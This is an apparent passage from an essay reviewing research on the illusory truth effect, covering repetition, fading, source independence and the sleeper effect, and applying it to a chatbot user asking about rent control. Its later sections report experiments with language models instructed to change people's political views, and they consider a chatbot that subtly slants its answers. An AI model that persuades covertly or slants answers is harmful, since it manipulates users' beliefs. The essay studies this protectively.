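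The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but this does not mean that people prefer ease to knowledge. In the example, she still rejects the repeated falsehood 63 times in 100 because she knows better. Knowledge lowers the chance that she will accept the claim, whether or not she has seen it before, but repetition still raises that chance.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, December 2025) returns to the model in which fluency dominates. Any comparison of these models depends on how well researchers can tell what each person knows. If people guess correctly on the knowledge test, some items they don't know are counted as known, and these will show the ordinary effect even if everyone consults knowledge first. With the numbers above, if a quarter of the "known" items were lucky guesses, the average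 gain under the knowledge-first model would double from 2 points to 4. That is still far below 18, but real data are noisier than the example, and the true values of K and F may be closer together.

Age may also matter. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, gave participants statements that contradicted information in their memory, and concluded that older adults rely on their knowledge even when a statement is easy to read. Motivating people has worked less well. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* found that a cue intended to motivate participants made no difference, even when they had relevant knowledge. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which the effect also persisted when participants were paid for accurate answers.

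### Highly implausible claims

Repetition seems not to increase belief in some absurd statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", an example from Riesthuis and Woods. Ye and colleagues list extreme implausibility as an exception to the effect, but Henderson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook as showing that repetition makes both plausible and implausible statements seem truer.

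The scale may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that repetition raises people's impressions of every statement's truth by 0.37 standard deviations and that these impressions follow a bell curve. If half of people would call a statement true when it is new, 64 per cent would do so after repetition. If only 1 per cent would call it true when new, the share rises to 2.5 per cent. An experiment with a hundred people would probably detect the 14-point gain and miss the 1.5-point one. On a rating scale, almost everyone gives the lowest score to the claim that the Earth is square, whether it is new or repeated.

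One repetition will not persuade many chatbot users of something they find ridiculous, whether it has no effect on such claims or an effect that experiments fail to detect. Repetition is more of a concern for claims that users find neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as a disputed figure on rents or a half-remembered side effect of a medicine.

### Climate claims among people who reject them

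Theories of motivated reasoning predict that people will resist claims that conflict with their side of a public argument, even claims they know little about. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction with Americans who accept climate science, in the experiments that Nieman Lab reported. Their results show most clearly what a higher truth rating does and doesn't mean.

Participants saw a mixture of claims for eight seconds each, spent fifteen minutes on other tasks, and then rated repeated and new claims from one (definitely false) to six (definitely true). In the first experiment, claims that favoured climate sceptics averaged 2.88 when new and 3.37 when repeated. In the second, which had more than twice as many participants, the averages were 3.18 and 3.78. The increase for claims in line with climate science was slightly larger, but not significantly so.

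Jiang and colleagues then checked whether participants had failed to notice which side a claim favoured. When they counted only the claims that each participant had classed as sceptical, repetition still raised the average, from 2.46 to 3.14. Among the 36 participants in the most worried group, which the survey scale calls "Alarmed", it rose from 2.97 to 3.50.

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so repetition moved most of these averages from the "false" side towards the middle, and in one case a little beyond it. On average, the worried participants became unsure about individual claims that they had previously leaned against, but they did not come to think that the sceptics were right. An average can't show whether everybody became a little less certain or a few people accepted the claims outright. The samples were also small, because Jiang and colleagues applied exclusion rules set in advance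 and dropped 47 of 99 people in the first experiment and 77 of 197 in the second, for looking up answers or failing a check meant to catch automated responses.

Rating a claim as true also involves less than believing it. A person who believes a claim uses it when thinking about other things, repeats it to friends, and may act on it. A rating may reflect only how easy the sentence felt at that moment and have no further consequences. The experiments with implied statements, in which a false premise about the Tour de France changed people's judgments of what followed from it, come closer to measuring belief, because people reasoned from the claim. Jiang and colleagues asked about attitudes to climate science before participants saw the claims, so their design could not show whether repetition altered those attitudes.

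### Opinions

Opinions are closer to attitudes than trivia are. Someone who rates "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime" as true reveals something about her politics as well as her view of the evidence. For many years, the usual evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer was a 1989 study by Arkes, Hackett and Boehm, which about 55 articles cite for that purpose. Riesthuis and Woods point out that the study never tested opinions separately, and that the test it did report was not statistically significant. They therefore ran three experiments with 552 people.

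In the first two experiments, participants read each statement and classified it as fact or opinion based on its wording. After five minutes of Tetris, they rated repeated and new statements for truth from one to seven. Repetition raised ratings of false factual statements from 3.84 to 4.33 and ratings of true ones by 0.16. It did not raise ratings of general opinions, such as the claim that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s, in either experiment. Political opinions, which appeared only in the second experiment, averaged 4.14 when new and 4.18 when repeated.

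Riesthuis and Woods also report a reversal. When they counted only the repeated opinions that participants had correctly classed as opinions, these averaged 3.78, against 3.99 for new ones. But people probably class a statement as a fact more readily if they think it is true, so excluding the misclassed opinions would remove some of the highest ratings. The researchers could not make the same exclusion for the new opinions, because participants had not classed them. The comparison could therefore show a reversal even if repetition had no effect.

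In the third experiment, participants sorted the same statements by topic, such as history or sport, instead of into facts and opinions. This time repetition raised ratings of general opinions from 4.67 to 4.79 and of political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83. Both rises were 0.12, and Riesthuis and Woods had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.2 would be too small to matter, although their data could not rule out a difference of 0.2. Ratings of true factual statements also rose by only 0.12, so the opinions were no more resistant to repetition than these facts.

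What people do when they first read an opinion seems to matter more than the fact that it is an opinion. They are probably protected from the illusory truth effect if they notice that they are reading an opinion, but not if they are thinking about something else. A chatbot rarely writes "in my opinion". It may state its view that a rent cap is a poor way to help tenants in the same tone as the date the cap took effect, which gives users little help in telling opinion from fact.

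### From truth ratings to sharing

Few experiments on one repetition measure anything beyond truth ratings, but Vellani and colleagues also measured willingness to share. In their first experiment, 160 people read 30 health statements for six seconds each. They then saw those statements again, mixed with 30 new ones, and rated each from 1 to 100 for truth and for how much they wanted to share it with other participants.

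Repeating false statements raised their average truth rating from 39.6 to 44.0, about a third of a standard deviation, and the average wish to share them from 25.8 to 27.8, about a ninth of a standard deviation. Participants rated true statements about 26 points higher than false ones for sharing, so repetition mattered much less than whether the statement was true.

Vellani and colleagues found that perceived truth accounted statistically for the whole effect of repetition on sharing. Each extra point of perceived truth went with an extra 0.62 points of sharing, so a rise of 3.7 points across all the statements predicts a rise of 2.3, close to the 2.2 they observed. This is consistent with repetition increasing sharing by making statements seem truer, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not vary perceived truth independently. They also asked everyone to judge the truth of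 all the statements. Half the participants did so before the questions about sharing, which may have led them to think about truth more than they would have on their own phones.

A second experiment, with general-knowledge statements, gave a similar result. Its 100 participants imagined running a Twitter account about general knowledge, and repetition raised their wish to post false statements from 1.97 to 2.10 on a six-point scale. Nobody in either experiment published anything on social media. Earlier experiments on political news had given mixed results, and Vellani and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may outweigh the small effect of repetition on such news. If so, repetition's effect on truth ratings could carry over to action least for the political subjects that most worry people about chatbots.

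### Warnings and early accuracy checks

Experimenters often tell participants that some of the statements are false. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.34 when this warning came before the first exposure and 0.44 when there was no such warning, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for other features. The effect was about the same with a warning just before the test (0.38) as without one (0.37).

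These comparisons are a poor test of warnings, though. Ye and colleagues excluded interventions meant to reduce the effect, so many of the warnings they counted were probably part of the ordinary instructions. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, they could not tell whether participants had received a warning at the start. Warnings have worked better in experiments designed to test them. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman found in 2020 that a warning reduced the effect if it came with the instructions for the first reading, but not if it came just before the test. According to Jiang and colleagues, explaining the effect to participants or warning them about false statements weakens it without removing it.

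Asking people to judge truth when they first read a statement reduces the illusory truth effect much more. The average effect falls to 0.10, with an interval that includes zero, against 0.47 for people who only read or listen. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of early check also protected professional content moderators. The question may make people search their memory for what they know and rely less on how easily they process the statement. Henderson and colleagues mention another possibility, that people who have already rated a statement try to give the same answer again. If so, an experiment that asks the same question twice in half an hour would overstate the protection.

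In the 1977 experiment, students judged the truth of every statement at every session, yet their ratings of the repeated ones still rose over the first two weeks. This fits the later finding that the protection from such checks wears off within days. A tenant who stops to ask whether a chatbot's claim is true will probably resist it better if she sees it again that afternoon. But the students' results suggest that it will still seem truer to her if she sees it two weeks later.

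## Many repetitions and the passage of time

The pooled estimate of 0.37 standard deviations covers only one earlier reading, but the tenant could see the same claim dozens of times, with a week between readings in which the effect could fade. Some experiments vary the dose, meaning how often people see a statement before they judge it. Others show each statement once and vary the delay before the test.

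### From one repetition to 27

Psychologists have rarely tested the effect of repeating a statement many times. When Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber published *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* in 2021, they knew of only four earlier studies that had repeated a statement more than three times.

In the first of two online experiments, 51 American adults read 50 obscure but true statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds, and participants then rated how interesting it was. Ten statements appeared once, and the others appeared three, five, seven or nine times, all in random order, so the session took nearly an hour. A week later, participants rated how true those statements and 50 new ones seemed, from one to six. The second experiment used the same procedure with 57 people aged 18 to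 35, who saw 32 statements, each shown 1, 9, 18 or 27 times.

For *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel sent people in the United States five text messages a day for 15 days in May 2020. Each message contained a true or false trivia statement, and recipients were asked how interesting it was. On the sixteenth day, 435 of the recipients rated ten key statements from one (definitely false) to six (definitely true). Each statement had appeared in 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 of the messages. Fazio and colleagues count the final survey as a view, so they report these numbers as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 views.

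The table shows average truth ratings. The text-message figures come from the researchers' fitted curve, and the others are observed averages.

| Earlier exposures | Up to 9 repetitions | Up to 27 repetitions | Text messages (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 4.51 | | 4.34 |
| 5 | 4.49 | | |
| 7 | 4.49 | | 4.59 |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 | |
| 15 | | | 4.84 |
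| 18 | | 4.72 | |
| 27 | | 4.87 | |

More exposures raised the ratings in all three experiments, but by less and less. In the experiment with up to 27 repetitions, the first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight added a total of 0.52, and the last eighteen added a total of 0.09. The text messages raised ratings of true and false statements equally, although people rated the true ones almost a point higher throughout.

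### What a logarithmic curve means

Both teams describe the relationship as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of viewings adds the same amount. As a formula:

rating = a + b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement, and b is the gain from each doubling of the number of viewings. The "+ 1" counts the viewing at the test. In the text-message study, a is 3.84 and b is 0.25. After one earlier message, the survey is the second viewing, which is one doubling, so the rating rises to 4.09. After three, it is the fourth viewing, which is two doublings, so the rating rises to 4.34.

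Going from eight viewings to sixteen takes eight more messages, and together they add the same quarter of a point that a single message added at the start. Each of those eight is worth about 0.03 points. (The article's text describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, which would be about 0.17 per doubling. But the researchers coded each doubling as one unit, so the larger figure follows from their model.)

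Fazio and colleagues found that this curve fitted their data better than a straight line. Hassan and Barber made a similar comparison for each participant. The average correlation between ratings and the number of repetitions was 0.46 in the experiment with fewer repetitions and 0.47 in the other. With the logarithm of the number of repetitions, the correlations rose to 0.52 and 0.56. Fitting the formula to the averages in the table gives b values of 0.24 in one experiment and 0.23 in the other. These are close to the figure for the text messages, even though Hassan and Barber packed the repetitions into an hour and tested people a week later, while Fazio and colleagues spread them over two weeks and tested people the next day.

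The fitted logarithmic formula is less accurate at the ends of the curve. In the experiment with up to 27 repetitions, it predicts less than half of the observed gain from the first exposure. Between 9 and 27 exposures, when ratings nearly stopped rising, it predicts a gain of 0.34 points, about four times the observed gain.

Hassan and Barber compared the logarithm only with a straight line, so their test cannot rule out a curve that reaches a ceiling. They note that ratings seem to approach a limit after nine repetitions, but this may be because participants got bored during the 440 trials, which took a little over an hour. The text messages are closer to ordinary life, but nobody received the same one more than 15 times.

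Individual responses also differ from the average curve. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions for about 85 per cent of Hassan and Barber's participants, and stayed level or fell for the rest.

### Why the gains shrink

The usual theories of the effect don't predict whether the tenth repetition matters as much as the first. Fazio and colleagues examined this with a computer simulation based on MINERVA 2, a model of memory from the 1980s.

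In the simulation, each reading stores an incomplete copy of the statement. When the statement comes up again, the program compares it with every stored copy and adds up the similarities to measure its familiarity. A statement more familiar than those around it gets a higher truth rating. In one version, every reading stores an equally good copy, so the fifteenth adds about as much familiarity as the first. This version could not reproduce the participants' ratings. A second version, which stores poorer copies of statements that are already more familiar, reproduced them well.

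The researchers suggest that people pay less attention to a statement they have already seen, but they present this as only one possible explanation for the curve. If it is correct, the way a chatbot repeats a claim could matter. A user who recognises the usual paragraph on rent control will probably skim it, as the recipients of the fifteenth text message may have done. If the claim comes with a new example in answer to a different question, she may read it properly, and her ratings might level off later than the recipients' did. Neither team reworded its statements, so their experiments cannot show whether this happens.

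The timing of the repetitions could matter for the same reason. Fazio and colleagues sent some statements on consecutive days just before the survey and spread others across the two weeks, and found no significant difference between the two schedules. But the daily messages were the most recent. Spreading messages out may have made each one more effective while giving the early ones more time to fade, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which spaced repetitions had more effect than bunched ones.

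### Fading over a day, a week and a month

The best evidence on fading comes from *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021). A journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. Participants in the United Kingdom read 64 trivia statements once and sorted them by topic. They then rated statements for truth from one to seven immediately, and again after a day, a week and a month. Each time they rated 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. The analysis included 567 people, of whom 507 completed all four tests.

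| Delay | Repeated | New | Difference | Share of immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

More than 40% of the illusory truth effect disappeared within a day. The decline then slowed, and about half of what remained after a week was still there after a month. The difference between repeated and new statements was statistically significant at every delay.

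These results count against the forgetting explanation, which predicts that the effect grows with time. But the statements came from a neutral experiment, which participants had no reason to distrust.

The decline over time is less clear in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. The average effect was 0.46 when the test followed immediately, 0.33 when it came later the same day, 0.36 after a delay of up to a week, and 0.25 after more than a week. As in the longitudinal experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the effect was largest immediately and smallest, though still positive, after the longest delay. But more than half of it remained after more than a week, compared with about a fifth after a month in Henderson's experiment. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, the steady decline disappeared, and studies that tested people later the same day had smaller effects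 than those that waited up to a week.

A meta-analysis is a weak test of delay, because the studies with long delays differ from the others in their statements and tasks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of delay is hard to isolate in pooled data. They also counted a study as having no delay if its report did not mention one. The 2010 meta-analysis had the same difficulty and found no relationship with delay.

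Earlier experiments that varied the delay gave conflicting results. Henderson and colleagues cite one that found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, and another that found an effect nearly twice as large after a few minutes as after a week. Their own experiment deserves more weight because it was much larger and tested the same people at every delay, with statements rotated between the tests. The meta-analysis is more useful for showing that, across many kinds of study, some effect usually lasts more than a week.

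The size of the effect after a week is still uncertain. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single exposure raised ratings by 0.51 and 0.62 points a week later, about twice the 0.27 points that Henderson and colleagues found on a slightly longer scale.

### When repetition makes people suspicious

Ratings levelled off in the trivia experiments without clearly falling, but with persuasive messages they often fall. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, reviews research on repeated messages and finds steady gains, no change and steady losses, among other results. For persuasive messages, the most common pattern is an inverted U, in which attitudes improve at first and then worsen. The studies that found steady gains mostly used drawings or meaningless syllables, which people would not see as attempts to persuade them.

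Most of these studies measured attitudes, not truth ratings. An exception is a 2013 experiment by Koch and Thomas Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The statement that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared in the interview one, three, five or seven times.

The researchers' statistical model suggested that repetition had two opposing effects. It made the statement more believable, as in the trivia experiments, but it also made readers more likely to see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which led them to trust the founder less and rate the statement as less true. The model separates these effects using correlations, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied suspicion alone.

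In a separate experiment, Koch and Zerback (*Wiederholung und Wahrheit*) varied how often people saw a political campaign slogan. There were signs that its credibility rose and then fell as repetitions increased, but repetition made it more credible only to people who already knew something about the topic. This is surprising if knowledge is supposed to protect people, and it suggests that repetition may do little for a slogan that means nothing to the reader.

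The backlash seems to depend on whether readers see a motive, as noticing the repetition does not seem to be enough to cause it. Hassan and Barber told participants in advance that some statements would appear more than once, and people who see a sentence 27 times in about an hour will almost certainly notice. Henderson and colleagues found the largest effect in the immediate test, when participants were most likely to recognise the statements. But nobody has an obvious interest in convincing participants of a giraffe's gestation period, while the founder of a microcredit scheme has a clear interest in praising it.

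Koch proposes that people who notice a repeated message may either get used to it and stop thinking about it, or start to examine it and recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. He also criticises older theories for counting exposures without considering the time between them, since seven mentions in one article are much more conspicuous than seven in seven weeks.

On both counts, a chatbot is less likely than a campaign to provoke suspicion. The tenant asked the question herself, the answer reads like neutral information, and she sees it once a week. That could change if the chatbot brought up the costs of rent control when she had asked about a broken boiler. If she then suspected an agenda, she might trust its other answers less too, as readers of the interview lost trust in the founder.

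### A claim met every week for a year

Suppose the tenant encounters the same claim in 52 weekly conversations and then rates how true it is. The text-message formula predicts that her rating would rise by 0.25 × log₂(53), or about 1.4 points, from 3.8 (a little below "possibly true") to 5.3 (a little above "probably true"). This is a large change, but less than six times the gain from a single conversation, and half of it would come by about the sixth week.

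If her ratings levelled off as they did in the experiment with up to 27 repetitions, the year would add about 1.2 points, twice what one exposure added in that experiment. On this evidence, 52 weekly repetitions have between two and six times the effect of one exposure.

Even these figures may be too high, because neither formula allows for a full week of fading between exposures. Most of the repeated text messages came between one and four days apart. If a single reading keeps only 40 per cent of its effect after a week, as in the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the tenant would lose much of each early gain before the next conversation. The effect of a claim she has met twenty times may fade more slowly than that of a claim she has met once, but measuring this would require an experiment that varied the number of exposures and the delay together.

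In a 1991 study by Hal Arkes, Lawrence Boehm and Xu, the closest match to her schedule, people rated the truth of statements in six weekly sessions. Ratings rose at the second session, but no later session differed significantly from the one before it. Hassan and Barber think the later gains were real but too small to detect from one session to the next. Fazio and colleagues suggest that judging the truth at every session weakened the effect. The tenant is unlikely to judge each answer, so repetition could influence her more than it influenced those participants.

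None of these experiments followed repeated exposure for longer than six weeks. None used a source that wrote new answers each time or that people consulted with their own questions. The experiments with the most repetitions used trivia, so they don't show whether someone with a stake in a claim, such as a tenant whose rent depends on it, would respond the same way.

No one argued with the participants between exposures, either. The tenant's neighbours and landlord may dispute the claim the same week the chatbot repeats it, and a curve fitted to undisputed trivia can't predict what she will believe after hearing both sides.

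## One source repeating a claim, or several

When a chatbot makes the same claim in three answers, the claim still has only one source, so a careful listener would give the second and third answers almost no extra weight. If people do discount them, a single chatbot could gain little influence by repeating itself.

### Who repeats a claim, and how true it seems

In one experiment in Roggeveen and Johar's *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity* (2002), 80 students read invented testimonials for Australian products, such as "Billabong shampoo leaves hair shiny with no residue", over two sessions. Some repeated claims carried the same customer's name both times, and others carried a different name each time. Students rated the two kinds about the same on a seven-point truth scale, with averages of 4.30 for claims from one customer and 4.29 for claims from two. New claims with one name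 averaged 3.87.

However, the students may not have noticed the second customer. When asked how many people had made each repeated claim, they answered 1.36 on average when one person had made it and 1.42 when two had.

A further experiment, with 60 students, made the sources more obvious by attributing the claims to consumer groups in Canberra, Perth and Sydney. Repetition by three groups raised ratings of implausible claims from 4.19 to 5.24 on a nine-point scale, while repetition by one group raised them to 4.68. Neither kind of repetition raised ratings of plausible claims. Roggeveen and Johar conclude that extra sources help when a claim is hard to believe, but the evidence is weak. They used a one-sided test, and the increase from three groups would not have been significant on a two-sided one. They also report no direct test of three groups against one.

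Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, ran larger experiments and fixed some of these problems. They showed 229 American adults true news headlines three times each, beside a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared the headline. Some headlines appeared with the same person each time and others with three different people. Participants then rated the headlines without the photographs. Repetition by one person raised ratings by 0.15 points on a six-point scale, and repetition by three people raised them by 0.13. They had chosen a sample large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points.

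In another experiment, with 227 people, the three sharers each used a different news outlet's wording, which should have made them look more independent. The ratings were still almost identical, at 3.82 for three people and 3.81 for one person repeating the same words.

Participants in the first of these experiments remembered headlines from one person as coming from 1.92 people on average, and headlines from three people as coming from 2.11. Even the one-third of participants who best remembered the difference rated both kinds of headline about equally true. A chatbot that repeats a claim may therefore raise its truth ratings about as much as several people making the claim would, and the tenant may later overestimate how many sources she heard.

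### Who repeats an opinion, and how popular it seems

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) studied a different outcome, how widely people think others share an opinion. They gave 177 undergraduates comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners who favoured preserving open space. Students who read one comment estimated that 57 per cent of the state's homeowners agreed. Those who read three comments from one man estimated 66 per cent, and those who read the same three comments from three people estimated 72 per cent.

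Weaver and colleagues say that one person's repetition had, on average, 90 per cent of the influence of three people. That figure seems to be the ratio of the two estimates, since 66 is about 91 per cent of 72. Compared with the 57 per cent for a single comment, one man's repetition added 9 points and the three people added 15, so his repetition added about 60 per cent as much as they did.

Repetition can raise estimates of support even when it looks accidental. In another experiment, 305 students read an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian party, and some of them saw two extra copies on the page that looked like a software quirk. The extra copies raised estimates of support within the party from 38 to 44 per cent. The rise remained when the researchers counted only students who knew that they had read identical copies from one person.

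Prior knowledge offered some protection. Most students knew it was unusual for a Republican to want the party to soften its position on abortion, and repetition didn't raise their estimates when a Republican writer expressed that view. But in a similar experiment at Princeton, repetition did raise estimates after students spent five minutes reading an unrelated article.

A person can think an opinion is popular without holding it. Weaver and colleagues contrast their results with a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty, in which three arguments for comprehensive exams from one student persuaded other students no more than one argument did. The tenant's chatbot is also not one of her neighbours, so she may learn less about local opinion from its repeated answers than from a homeowner's comments.

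### Several reports from one origin

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when several reports rely on the same authority. They randomly assigned 240 American adults to three groups and gave them invented news articles about the Japanese economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. The third group read one article of each kind.

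Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. Citing four experts raised the average by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Participants could mostly identify which experts they had read about, so they had not simply missed the repetition.

Readers might reasonably assume that an expert is well qualified if four journalists consult him. The researchers therefore replaced the articles with essays on a Swedish tax policy by students who clearly could not have checked the claims. Independent sources now added 12 points, and a shared source added 11. Asking people to identify the sources before giving their opinion did not remove the effect.

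The table shows average scores from several of these experiments. The "New or single" column gives ratings of claims that were new to participants or, for open space, estimates from participants who had read one comment.

| Material | Outcome | New or single | One source repeated | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claims | Truth, 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 4.30 | 4.29 |
| Implausible product claims | Truth, 1 to 9 | 4.19 | 4.68 | 5.24 |
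| Headlines, same wording | Truth, 1 to 6 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Headlines, reworded by several sharers | Truth, 1 to 6 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Open space in New Jersey | Estimated support | 57% | 66% | 72% |

Pillai and Fazio, however, cite later research by Connor Desai and colleagues (2022), which found that people were more confident in claims with several independent sources of evidence than in claims with one repeated source. They also cite a 2018 study by Whalen and colleagues as evidence that people give less weight to sources that depend on the same data.

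These findings may conflict less than they seem to. With 80 people in each group, Yousif and colleagues could not have ruled out an advantage of about eight points for independent experts. People may slightly discount repeated claims that share an origin and still give them too much weight. Yousif and colleagues also found that people discount repeated reports of something a witness could see directly, so people are able to do this, even if they seldom do it for claims about economics or tax policy.

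### Claims from a source that people distrust

Distrusting a source lowers belief in its claims but does not cancel the effect of repetition. Roggeveen and Johar describe a 1992 study by Begg, Anas and Farinacci in which repeated statements from a credible source received the highest truth ratings, followed by repeated statements from a source without credibility, and then new statements. *Reading is believing* reports that repetition made statements from both a reliable and an unreliable source seem more valid to undergraduates, whether they learned about the unreliable source before or after reading.

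People can discount a source only if they remember it when they judge the claim. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be why labels about a source's reliability help in some experiments and not in others. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* argues that older people may be especially at risk, because memory for where a claim came from declines with age while the sense of familiarity hardly changes. A 1998 study by Law, Hawkins and Craik, which Roggeveen and Johar review, fits this argument. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to attribute a repeated claim to a source outside the experiment, and repetition increased their belief more. Both age differences disappeared when participants pictured the claim as they first read it.

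### The disputed sleeper effect

A claim might persuade people more later than it did at first if they forget why they distrusted it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues found it in American soldiers during the Second World War. An army propaganda film had changed the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

Hovland's group first thought that the soldiers had forgotten the source. But in later experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source after their opinions had shifted, so the researchers proposed that people remembered both the message and the source but no longer connected them. Other psychologists often failed to reproduce the effect, and in a 1974 paper Gillig and Greenwald asked whether it was time to abandon the idea.

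Greenwald, Pratkanis and others later ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the reason for distrust came after the message. They proposed that the influence of the message and the influence of the reason for distrust fade at different speeds. Suppose an article would move a trusting reader by 10 points, and learning that a lobbyist wrote it removes 8 of them. If, two weeks later, the article's influence has faded to 4 points and the distrust to 1, the net shift has grown from 2 points to 3. For a trusting reader, it has shrunk from 10 to 4. The claim regains some force, but much less than it would have had from a trusted source on the first day.

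A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín found a sleeper effect when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact. The effect was stronger when the reason came after the message. It is probably real, but the conditions it needs may not be common in ordinary life. A user who returns to a chatbot every week is also regularly reminded of the source, which should slow any separation between the claim and its source in memory.

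Repetition may also affect trust. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports, from four preregistered experiments, that repeating a source's statements makes the source seem more credible. This lends some support to Morrin and colleagues' proposal that users come to trust a chatbot more over time. If the tenant starts out sceptical, repetition could reduce her scepticism while making the claims more familiar.

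### Labels that identify an AI author

Many governments are considering requiring labels on AI-written content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, tested whether such labels weaken persuasion. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as importing prescription drugs and paying college athletes. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, the researchers told some participants that an expert AI system had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

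The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect attitudes, judgments of the message's accuracy or willingness to share it. Older participants were slightly more sceptical of messages with the AI label.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the human was an expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written advice thought it less competent but were just as willing to use it. The label in the *PNAS Nexus* study called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

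A chatbot user already knows that she is talking to an AI, so a label would add no information. The experiment suggests that this knowledge doesn't protect her, possibly because it gives her no reason to think that the answer is slanted.

### Warnings about an AI's motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people such a reason. They warned people that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their views. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5.

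Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 36.8 to 59.5). Telling people which side the model would argue for did not make the warning significantly more effective. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, which suggests that people became warier of political persuasion in particular. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

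The warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction is about a quarter by this calculation, compared with the headline figure of a half. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 has an interval from 0.5 to 16.3, so the share is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

The warning could also have removed more of the true persuasive effect than these figures show. The model argued against each person's starting position unless that position was near the middle. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the 8.4 points may be this drift, which a warning cannot prevent.

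### Whether a warning would last

Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after a single conversation. Over a year of use, the tenant could forget a warning she saw once. If the warning appeared before every conversation, she might stop reading it, much as people seem to pay less attention to a statement they have seen many times.

Orchinik and Rand put their warning before the conversation, which is somewhat reassuring because research suggests the sleeper effect is less likely when the warning comes first. But Grady, Ditto and Loftus found in 2021 that people's belief in fake headlines rose over two weeks even when a warning had come before the headline. The warnings still helped, but less than they had at first.

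Even if a warning kept halving the effect of each conversation, it might not halve the influence of a year's conversations. If each conversation adds the same amount, halving every gain also halves the total. But if the total influence approaches a ceiling, smaller gains may only mean that it takes longer to get there.

An ordinary chatbot with a slight lean may also be harder to guard against than one instructed to persuade. In the experiments, people who were warned could see the model openly arguing against them. The tenant sees a calm summary that gives one side a little more space, and may find nothing suspicious in it. A general warning could also make her distrust accurate answers, so its value depends on whether she gets better at telling them from slanted ones.

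### Asking several chatbots

The tenant might try to check an answer by asking three chatbots the same question. If all three say that rent control reduces the number of flats, she will probably be reassured, but whether she should be depends on how independent the chatbots are. Developers train different models on overlapping collections of text, and chatbots that search the web may find the same pages.

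In the earlier example, two people answer a question with five options, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If they work independently, they are right 90 per cent of the time when they agree. Now suppose two chatbots are also each right 60 per cent of the time, but half the time the second gives the same answer as the first because of what they share, and otherwise it works independently. They will agree 70 times in 100 and both be right 48 times, so when they agree they are right only 69 per cent of the time. That is a little better than one chatbot alone and much worse than two independent ones.

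Comparing the two chatbots' mistakes would show how much they share. If they were independent, they would give the same wrong answer in 25 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. If half of their answers were shared, the figure would be 79 per cent. Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers, but measuring it is harder on disputed subjects like rent control, where a shared slant may not count as an error.

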